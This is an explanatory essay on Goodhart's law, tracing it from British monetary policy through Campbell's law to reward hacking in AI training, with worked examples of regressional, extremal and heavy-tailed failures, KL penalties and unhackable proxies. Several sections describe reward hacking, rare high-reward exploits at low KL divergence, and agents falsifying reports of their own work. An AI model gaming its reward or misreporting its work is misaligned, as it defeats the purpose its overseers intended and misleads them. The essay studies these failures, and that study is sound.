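# Proxy objectives, Goodhart's law and the difficulty of defining good through other people's utility

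## What are a proxy, a target and a utility function?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an agent pursues in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Schools pursue test scores in place of education, and police forces pursue solved cases in place of public safety. Goodhart's law is that such a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once somebody optimises it. The idea began as a remark about British monetary policy and spread through the social sciences. It now matters a good deal in artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems by having them maximise a numerical score that is nearly always a proxy for something else.

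One proposal is that a helpful agent should maximise other people's utility. On this view, an outcome is good to the extent that it satisfies the utility functions of the people it affects, where a utility function is a set of numbers that represents what one person prefers. The proposal names people's actual preferences as the target, but the agent would still rely on a proxy because it cannot observe utility functions directly. It has to infer each one, put them all on a common scale and combine them, and the result is an estimate.

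### Goodhart's remark and the Bank of England

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Many adopted a measure of the money supply as an intermediate objective, usually the one that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen. He said this was in line with "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

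Until 1971, British banks worked under official ceilings on lending and a cartel that fixed their interest rates. The Bank of England then abolished both in a reform known as Competition and Credit Control. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, Goodhart (1984) calls what followed troublesome and at times unhappy.

The Bank's economists had equations that predicted how much money people and companies would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted such equations to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and compared their predictions with the next ten quarters. The predictions for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, were too low in nine of the ten. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen only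 about one time in twenty if the equation is sound. The errors for M1, the narrow measure, were that large in only two quarters.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, traces the trouble to the gap between the rate that banks charged on loans and the rate they paid on deposits. Under the cartel this gap stayed constant, so no one could estimate its effect from data for those years. After 1971 the banks competed for market share and narrowed the gap. At times it turned negative, and a company could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, a practice known as the merry-go-round. Loans and deposits rose together, and in one half-year of 1973 M3 grew at an annualised rate of almost 30%. Goodhart judges that much of this growth was artificial and meant little for the real economy. The Bank made things worse when it called for "special deposits" to reduce the banks'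 funds, because this narrowed the gap further.

The case is weaker evidence for the law than its fame suggests. Hacche blames the reforms of 1971, which would have changed the banks' behaviour whether or not anyone was steering by M3. The contrast between M3 and M1 does not settle the matter either. M3, the "official index", was the one that became unreliable, as the law predicts, but Goodhart had warned early in 1971, before the reforms took effect, that they would make M3 misleading, because money would move into and out of the deposits it counted for reasons that had little to do with the wider economy. The remaining evidence is the pattern across countries, for which Goodhart's later account gives no figures. It does offer two reasons to expect the pattern. People whose behaviour a rule governs have an incentive to adjust to the rule, a point economists know as the Lucas critique. Authorities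 that have announced a number also have an incentive to show that they hit it, even if that means ignoring others' manipulation of the outcome.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. Her version is broader than Goodhart's because it leaves out both the statistics and the central bank. Strathern uses "target" for the number that people aim at, but from here on it means the thing they really want.

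### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. In a 1976 paper, later reprinted in a journal, Campbell (2011) held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws. Goodhart described how a number stops being informative, and Campbell added in his second law that the process it measures may also get worse.

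His police example contains both. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only once they had solved the case, which corrupted only the indicator. But the pressure also damaged justice itself, through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of earlier unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some he had not committed, because each confession raised the clearance rate.

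A school experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Soviet planners who judged a nail factory by the weight of its output got the largest nails, and those who judged it by the number of nails got the smallest.

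Campbell rightly called his evidence mostly anecdotal. His most persuasive case compares Chicago's elections with its census. The city took elaborate precautions against fraud in its elections and hardly any in its census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power. Until shortly before he wrote, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so hardly anyone had a reason to falsify it.

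### Target, proxy and optimisation pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, state these ideas in a form that covers banks, schools and machines. Let s be a possible state of the world. The target V assigns each state a number V(s) for how good it is by the standard that matters. The decision-maker does not know V(s) and acts on a proxy U(s), which it can measure. In Texarkana, V was what the children learned and U was the rise in their scores.

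In the simplest model, the decision-maker sets a threshold c and accepts only states whose score U(s) is at least c. Optimisation pressure is the strength of this selection. It increases when the decision-maker raises c, searches through more candidates before picking the highest-scoring one, or trains a system for longer on the score. Almost any sensible proxy correlates with its target in ordinary cases, which is why people choose it. Pressure moves the choice towards states with unusually high scores, where the correlation may not hold, for reasons ranging from measurement error to deliberate cheating.

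Optimising a proxy can still do some good after the proxy has lost much of its link with the target. If U rises by ten points while V rises by two, the increase in U overstates the improvement, but the outcome is still better. Overoptimisation is worse, because further increases in U go with decreases in V. Reward hacking is the usual AI term for scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose, as the Texarkana contractors did.

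### Utility functions

Suppose an assistant, which might be an official or a piece of software, controls a fund that can pay for a clinic or a park. The choice affects two people, Ana and Ben. Ana prefers the clinic and Ben prefers the park. The assistant's goal is to act for their good. Their rankings show only that they disagree, so it would help to know how strongly each of them feels.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can express this. They considered a person's preferences over gambles, and imposed four conditions:

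- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function u such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes.

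The proof suggests a way to measure u. We add a third outcome, in which the fund builds neither. Ana likes this least and the clinic best, so we set u(neither) = 0 and u(clinic) = 1. We then offer her a choice between the park for certain and a gamble that gives the clinic with probability p and neither otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.4, then u(park) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The same method, with the park at 1 and neither at 0, might give Ben a utility of 0.3 for the clinic.

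The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we replace u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the expected utility of every gamble changes from E[u] to a·E[u] + b. Since a is positive, whichever gamble had the higher expected utility still has it, so the new function describes the same preferences. With a = 100 and b = 20, Ana's utilities become 20 for neither, 60 for the park and 120 for the clinic. The gamble she found equal to the park still has the same expected utility as the park, since 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 20 = 60.

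Temperature works in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, and no fact about heat favours either scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, and they are also the same in all versions of Ana's utility, so the step from neither to the park is always 40% of the step from neither to the clinic. A nonlinear transformation can change these ratios. Squaring Ana's original numbers keeps the order clinic, park, neither, but it lowers the park to 0.16 while the gamble stays at 0.4. The squared numbers therefore wrongly rank the gamble above the park and no longer represent her attitude to risk.

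A utility function of this kind records a person's preferences, not her pleasure, and she can assign high utility to an outcome that does her no good. It also doesn't link Ana's unit to Ben's. Ana's 1 and Ben's 1 are both set by convention, so adding them together already assumes a way to compare the two people.

### Learning a utility function from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most familiar attempt in current AI to optimise what people want. Developers show a person two outputs of a language model and ask which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. To turn the answers into numbers, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry rule, which gives the probability that the person picks x over y as P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is the utility of an output. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and a larger β means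 that the person picks the output with higher utility more reliably. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give outputs the scores that best explain the recorded choices, and train the language model to produce outputs that score well. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this procedure as maximising a proxy under a budget. The target V is people's true reward, which nobody observes, the proxy U is the reward model, and the budget limits how far the trained model may move from its starting point. This movement is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over all possible outputs, weighted by their new probabilities.

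Ana's utilities for the clinic and the park differ by 0.6, so under the rule she chooses the clinic about 65% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 5. Now suppose a model recommends the clinic and the park equally often before training. If training doesn't change this, the KL divergence is zero. If the trained model recommends the clinic nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37, and if it always recommends the clinic, the divergence is 0.69. A larger KL budget permits more optimisation pressure.

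Utilities inferred from comparisons still have an arbitrary zero point and scale. Only the difference u(x) − u(y) enters the Bradley-Terry rule, so adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing, and doubling every utility while halving β leaves every probability the same. The von Neumann-Morgenstern method also measures strength of preference by the risks Ana would accept, whereas Bradley-Terry measures it by how consistently she chooses. These measures may not agree, since a person may choose the better of two nearly identical loaves every time but hesitate for weeks between two careers.

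### What the assistant has to do

To act for the good of Ana and Ben, the assistant must first infer a utility function for each of them from what they say and do. It must then find a scale for comparing a gain to Ana with a gain to Ben, and a rule for combining their utilities into one ranking of clinic and park. Finally, it must choose the option with the highest estimated value, and that estimate includes the errors from every earlier step. With two people and two options, the errors may do little harm. A more capable assistant that searches through thousands of plans is more likely to choose one that ranks first because its value was overestimated.

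The discussion below takes the last of these steps first, because optimisation can make any estimate diverge from its target. It then covers inference, the common scale and the combining rule, in that order.

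## How does optimising a proxy pull it away from its target?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) distinguished four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur only in unusual situations, where the normal relationship between score and target may not hold. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that does not improve the target. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the fact that someone is selecting on the score. A single case can involve more than one of these failures.

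### Regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, U = V + X, where V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. An option can score highly because it is good or because its error happens to be large, and the top scorers usually have some of both. If V and X have the same variance they are interchangeable, so on average each supplies half of any total, and an option that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. In general,

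E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The fraction is cov(V, U)/var(U), which here equals var(V)/var(U). For a score U of 4, the predicted true value V is 3.2 if the error has a quarter of the variance of V, and 0.8 if the error has four times the variance of V.

Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. He regards this mechanism as the mildest of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever score and target are not identical. Selecting on the score still helps. If the true value V and the error each have a variance of 1, the top 1% of options by score have an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for selecting on V itself and 0 for choosing at random.

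Choosing the option with the highest estimated value harms the decision-maker's forecast more than the choice itself. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because an overestimated option is more likely to be chosen. If three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten such options it averages about 1.54, and with a thousand about 3.2.

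When the true values differ, the analyst picks the best option more often and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. The analyst picks the best of these options 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

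Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) explains this for a general reader. When the prior and the errors are normally distributed, the remedy amounts to applying the regression formula. If all the errors have the same variance and every option has the same prior, the correction lowers the forecasts but does not change the ranking. If the error variances differ, it can change the decision. Suppose an assistant compares two plans of a kind whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate for the first plan is 2, from a careful study with an error variance of 0.25. The estimate for the second is 3, from a rough guess with an error variance of 4. The corrected values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the assistant should choose the first plan.

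Readers of Muehlhauser's post asked where the prior should come from. The question is hard to answer because the correction requires the variances of the true values and of the errors, and someone who can't observe V has to estimate both.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart

Garrabrant illustrates the extremal mechanism with sugar. Where humans evolved, sugar was scarce and sweet food was usually nutritious, so a taste for sweetness helped people choose nutritious food. People can now eat as much sugar as they like, and following the same taste makes them less healthy.

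His mathematical case shows why the problem may not be visible in ordinary data. Let U and V be normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, except that only points inside a circle are possible. Garrabrant does not specify the circle's size, so this example uses a radius of 5. The expected V rises with U at first and peaks at about 2.7 when U is near 3.7, because beyond that the circle excludes most of the points where V is also high. The expected V falls to about 2.0 when U is 4.5, and when U reaches 5 the only possible V is 0. Points this extreme are so rare that the overall correlation is still 0.8.

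Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal class in two. In the first kind, the formula linking score to target was always too simple, and selection moves to a region where the missing terms matter. In the second, the formula was right for the range it was based on, but the relationship changes outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

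The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene. Height and basketball skill are correlated, but taking up basketball won't make a person taller. A scout can still use skill to guess which of several strangers is tallest. Garrabrant uses this difference as a test for causal Goodhart, which disappears when one only selects cases with high scores and does nothing to raise them. The simplest example is a teacher who alters pupils' marks, which raises their scores but doesn't improve their learning. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures can occur even when the model is correct. A planner may understand local wind speeds perfectly well, but building enough windmills in one place will change the wind.

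Their best-known adversarial case is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. In this case the incentive makes the agent pursue the score, but an agent can also keep its own goal and exploit its knowledge of how someone else will choose. Suppose an official picks projects by their estimated benefit U = V + X, and a contractor decides which projects reach her. He puts forward those with both a large overestimate and a large profit for him. His profit is unrelated to the error X across all possible projects, but the two are correlated among the projects she picks.

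Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law. This fits Campbell's police officers, who manipulated a number because others judged them by it, better than it fits the Bank of England's trouble with M3. The companies that borrowed money in order to deposit it wanted the interest and had no reason to care what happened to the statistic. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed.

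*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply, argues that the adversarial class is too broad to be very useful. The class covers a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place, a reward with the right maximum that pushes an agent the wrong way on the way there, and an agent that falsifies reports of its own work. The reply still accepts that the class is worth keeping and proposes subdividing it. Manheim answered that the joint paper had already described this class as the least clear of the four. He also argued that failures among several agents are the same as single-agent failures, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

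A further objection in the reply is that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. This is right for normally distributed errors. In the equal-variance example, an extra point of score adds half a point of expected value at a score of 4, just as it does at a score of 1. The correlation between score and value drops from 0.71 among all options to about 0.30 among the top 1%, but only because the top scores are close together. With other kinds of error, however, the score can stop predicting the value.

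### Why the tails of the error matter

Suppose the options' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each option's score equals its true value, except that a fault adds 10 points to one option in a thousand. A decision-maker accepts every option above a minimum score and then raises the minimum.

| Minimum score | Accepted options with the fault | Average true value of accepted options |
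|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Moderate selection works well, but selection fails quickly once the minimum exceeds about 3, because excellent options become rare much faster than faulty ones do. If the decision-maker raised the minimum well above 10, the average would rise again, since even a faulty option would need some merit to pass. This recovery depends on the fault having a fixed size, and it might not happen if a still larger error is always possible.

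The relevant property of a distribution is its tail, meaning how fast the probability of exceeding x shrinks as x grows. In a light-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential function. In a normal distribution, for example, fewer than 1% of the draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

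*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the effect by comparing different ways of reaching the same high score, where the score is the sum of real value V and error X. If both are standard normal, a score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from V = 4 and X = 4 as from V = 0 and X = 8, so a high scorer almost certainly has a good deal of real value. If both instead have a heavy-tailed distribution in which the likelihood of x is proportional to exp(−√|x|), the combination of 0 and 8 is about three times as likely as 4 and 4, and this ratio grows with the score. High scores then come almost entirely from either value or error, and they come from error if it has the heavier tail.

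*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent V and X. If the tail of the error shrinks faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the expected V of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises.

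They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of the earlier post complained that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing one skill while learning another, and that a company would consider it a bad outcome if its alignment training left a model no better than before.

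### Weak, strong and benign regimes

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies outcomes by the correlation between score and value among the top scorers. This correlation approaches zero under weak Goodhart, so further selection is useless, and becomes negative under strong Goodhart, so further selection does harm.

Their example of the weak form has a target V spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. However large this error has to be to clear the threshold, the amount by which it overshoots has the same distribution. So past a certain point, raising the threshold no longer changes the distribution of V among the selected cases. The expected value of V levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at 0.58 if the average error is 1, only slightly above the average of 0.5 without selection.

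The example of the strong form uses a power-law error, which is heavy-tailed, with a standard deviation 1/256 of the target's. Score and target therefore have a correlation above 0.9999 before any selection. Even so, as the threshold rises, the expected target value of the selected options first increases and then drops sharply to the unselected average. A power-law error that exceeds a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Low-value options need a larger error to qualify, so those that do tend to exceed the threshold by more and get the highest scores.

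El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from such cases. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9 before selection, selecting fewer than about half of the options can already be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold generally. In another of their examples, the target also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, and the harm begins only when one selects about one option in four million. If the target has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1.

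El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the distributions that all these errors come from, but they also simulated a recommender system in which the error arises from how the system works. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends, and the measure understates how fast this happens. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the target had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best measured score had a target value of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They present this result as suggestive rather than as evidence about real systems.

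*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) introduces the term "benign" and redefines the strong and weak regimes by what happens to V. In the benign regime, the correlation among top scorers falls to zero but V still goes to its maximum, as in the regression example with normal errors. In the weak regime, the expected V stays below its maximum, and in the strong regime it falls to its minimum. The power-law case with the evenly spread target is strong by the older definition but weak by the newer one, because V falls only to its average.

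Majka and El-Mhamdi's main contribution is to let the error depend on the target. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected value of the options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c),

which has the same slope as the regression formula when c = 0. They prove this for the case where V has a larger variance than X. The top of the fraction is the covariance of score and target, so a jointly normal proxy that starts out positively correlated with its target can't turn harmful, however hard anyone selects on it.

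When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on V, selecting on the score can lower V. In their second example V is never below 0, and errors tend to be larger when V is small. Selection then drives the expected V to 0. If the error were independent of V, selection would never push the expected V below its average. Surprisingly, V falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected V to about a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to a sixteenth with a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has a thicker tail where V is lower. Selection then pushes the expected V down without limit.

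Selecting hard on a proxy can also fail when the error is light-tailed, if the error depends on the true value V. Kwa and colleagues take V as standard normal and suppose that the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. If every option had an error of that size, the expected value would keep rising with the threshold, by a fifth of a point for each extra point of score. Removing the errors from the best and worst options makes the proxy more accurate, but now only middling options can be overrated, and they far outnumber the good ones among options that pass a high threshold. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected value at 0. It is actually 1, since options with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass, but their point stands, because raising the threshold eventually brings almost no further gain.

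The reassuring results therefore depend on the assumption of independence, which readers of Thomas and Kwa's post doubted from the start. One gave the example of a proxy that counts smiling human faces. Smiles normally indicate happy people, but a world with far more replicas of people than people would score very well, even though its smiles would no longer indicate happiness. This failure is extremal Goodhart, and an independent noise term can't describe it. According to the reply in the same discussion that defended the name "catastrophic Goodhart", the extremal mechanism is more important overall, but the post was meant to model the regressional one.

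### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises the average of U minus a constant times the KL divergence from the starting model. They hope that a model close to the starting model will produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model.

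The proof constructs a new model by raising the probability of exceeding a very high reward t to c/t. Since each such output earns more than t, this adds about c or more to the average reward. Suppose the starting model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new model produces these outputs 1% of the time, compared with once in a billion for the starting model, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the new model produces them once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003. Moving from even odds between the clinic and the park to nine in ten for the clinic took a larger divergence, 0.37. If the starting model's reward followed a standard normal distribution, the same change at t = 1,000 would take a divergence of about 5,000.

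The new model behaves like the old one nearly all the time, so its users get little or no benefit. Kwa and colleagues also show that when V is light-tailed, a model with a tiny KL divergence can't have a much higher average V than the model it started from, so almost all of its high reward comes from error.

These results show that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed penalty, reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, and V may grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a set level. A model can then still raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and once the reward is large, a drop in the quality of its ordinary answers reduces it only slightly.

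Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear sign of them. When one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs from the language model Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with exceptionally high rewards. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in reward, so this was not a useful way to raise reward. A stronger search might find heavier tails, and later reward models may have them.

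If these errors are light-tailed, though, theory alone predicts that V keeps rising under optimisation, whereas experiments with other reward models have found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the theory leaves out a dependence between the errors and V, meaning that outputs with large errors may also tend to be bad.

Penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence prevents the failure that heavy tails allow. According to a comment on Thomas and Kwa's post, Cassidy Laidlaw proved in 2025 that the gap between proxy and true reward is limited when the chi-squared divergence is small and the two rewards are sufficiently correlated. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the example above, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000.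 However, under this penalty the trained model can hardly do anything that its starting model would almost never have done, so the method suits starting models that are already capable.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the tail results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It claims that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is better supported, because a fault that affects one option in a thousand is easy to miss in a modest sample, and the shape of a tail is even harder to observe. But whether optimisation does harm depends on the tails and on which options the errors favour, and nobody has shown that the harmful combination is the usual one. There are firmer results for proxies that leave out something people care about.

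## Can any imperfect proxy be safe to optimise fully?

Some imperfect proxies are safe to optimise fully, but theorists have found only narrow cases. The results on tails treat a proxy as the target plus a random error. But a designer can also leave something out of the proxy, often because nobody knows how to measure it, and the harm then does not depend on how errors are distributed.

### Proxies that leave something out

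*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy counts only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. Suppose the robot divides a budget of 9 among clinics (a), parks (b) and visits to people who live alone (c). The target is V = √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit of money spent on the same item does less good than the one before. Nobody can measure the good the visits do, so the proxy is U = √a + √b. The robot starts with a = b = 1 and c = 7, then moves money from visits to clinics and parks in equal amounts.

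| Clinics and parks, each | Visits | Proxy U | Target V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.4 | 0.2 | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point by each attribute's sensitivity, meaning how much the target gains per unit of resources spent on that attribute. At the start, sensitivity is 0.50 for clinics and parks but 0.19 for visits, so moving money from visits to clinics and parks helps. At 3 units each the sensitivities are equal, and after that, taking a unit from visits lowers the target by more than spending it elsewhere raises it.

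They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If any money were left for visits, the assistant could raise the proxy by moving some of it to clinics, so the optimisation would not have settled. This need not leave people worse off than before. From a start of a = b = 0.25 and c = 8.5, for example, full optimisation raises the target from 3.92 to 4.24.

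The loss can be unlimited only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and moving the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns of a suitable kind guarantee the second condition. In the example, the loss is limited because spending on visits can't go below zero. If each attribute x instead contributed −e^(−x) and could fall indefinitely, the same path would take the target from −0.74 at the start to −0.15 at 3 units each, then to −20 at 6 units and about −60,000 at 10. If a unit of money always did the same good wherever it went, moving money away from visits would do no overall harm.

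Under these conditions, the result holds for any optimisation algorithm and any choice of omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts, where the target combines advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimising a proxy that includes any two of these eventually leaves the target below its starting value. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measurements must put too little effort into the qualities those measurements omit.

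The model depends on competition for resources. An omitted attribute that costs nothing to maintain gives the robot no reason to reduce it.

### When a proxy can never mislead

A proxy would be safe without any assumption about resources if raising it could never lower the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. A proxy and a target are hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the target, and unhackable otherwise.

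Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1.

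The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected score is a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, with later times counting for less. Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time. If it now cleans the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%, the proxy rises by 0.1 and the target falls by 0.1. When policies can vary slightly in every direction, some change will raise the proxy and lower the target like this unless the two sets of rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. So over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, only these two kinds of pair are unhackable. The same is true among policies that already score close to the maximum.

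Finite lists of policies are an exception, including the list of all policies that never act at random in a finite problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any target, such a list has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, and a proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the target or reverses it. A designer who doesn't know the target may be unable to identify a safe proxy even where one exists.

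The 2026 paper also covers agents that have the right reward but an imperfect model of how the world responds to their actions. On large sets of policies, such a model will rank some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks them all correctly or all equally. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not generally avoid this problem. An assistant with a perfect measure of people's utility could therefore still choose badly because it misjudges what its plans will do.

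Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair counts as hackable even if the disagreement is tiny or the optimiser would never encounter it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, so it hardly matters that doing so would score badly on its proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a weaker definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the target under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy that does worse on the target than the base policy did. If the base policy is to leave the budget alone, full optimisation does worse than the base policy when the target starts at 4.65, but not when it starts at 3.92.

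### Why a proxy often helps before it harms

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why the target score can rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a finite problem, these points fill a solid with flat faces. The target and the proxy are each a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the two directions measures how wrong the proxy is.

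Optimisation typically starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. This also raises the target if the proxy's and target's directions are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the target. Suppose the two directions are 40° apart and a face turns the path 60° from the proxy's direction, on the side away from the target's. With both directions scaled to length 1, each unit of distance raises the proxy by cos 60° = 0.5 but changes the target by cos 100° ≈ −0.17. Each later turn makes the proxy rise more slowly per unit of distance, so further optimisation becomes more likely to lower the target.

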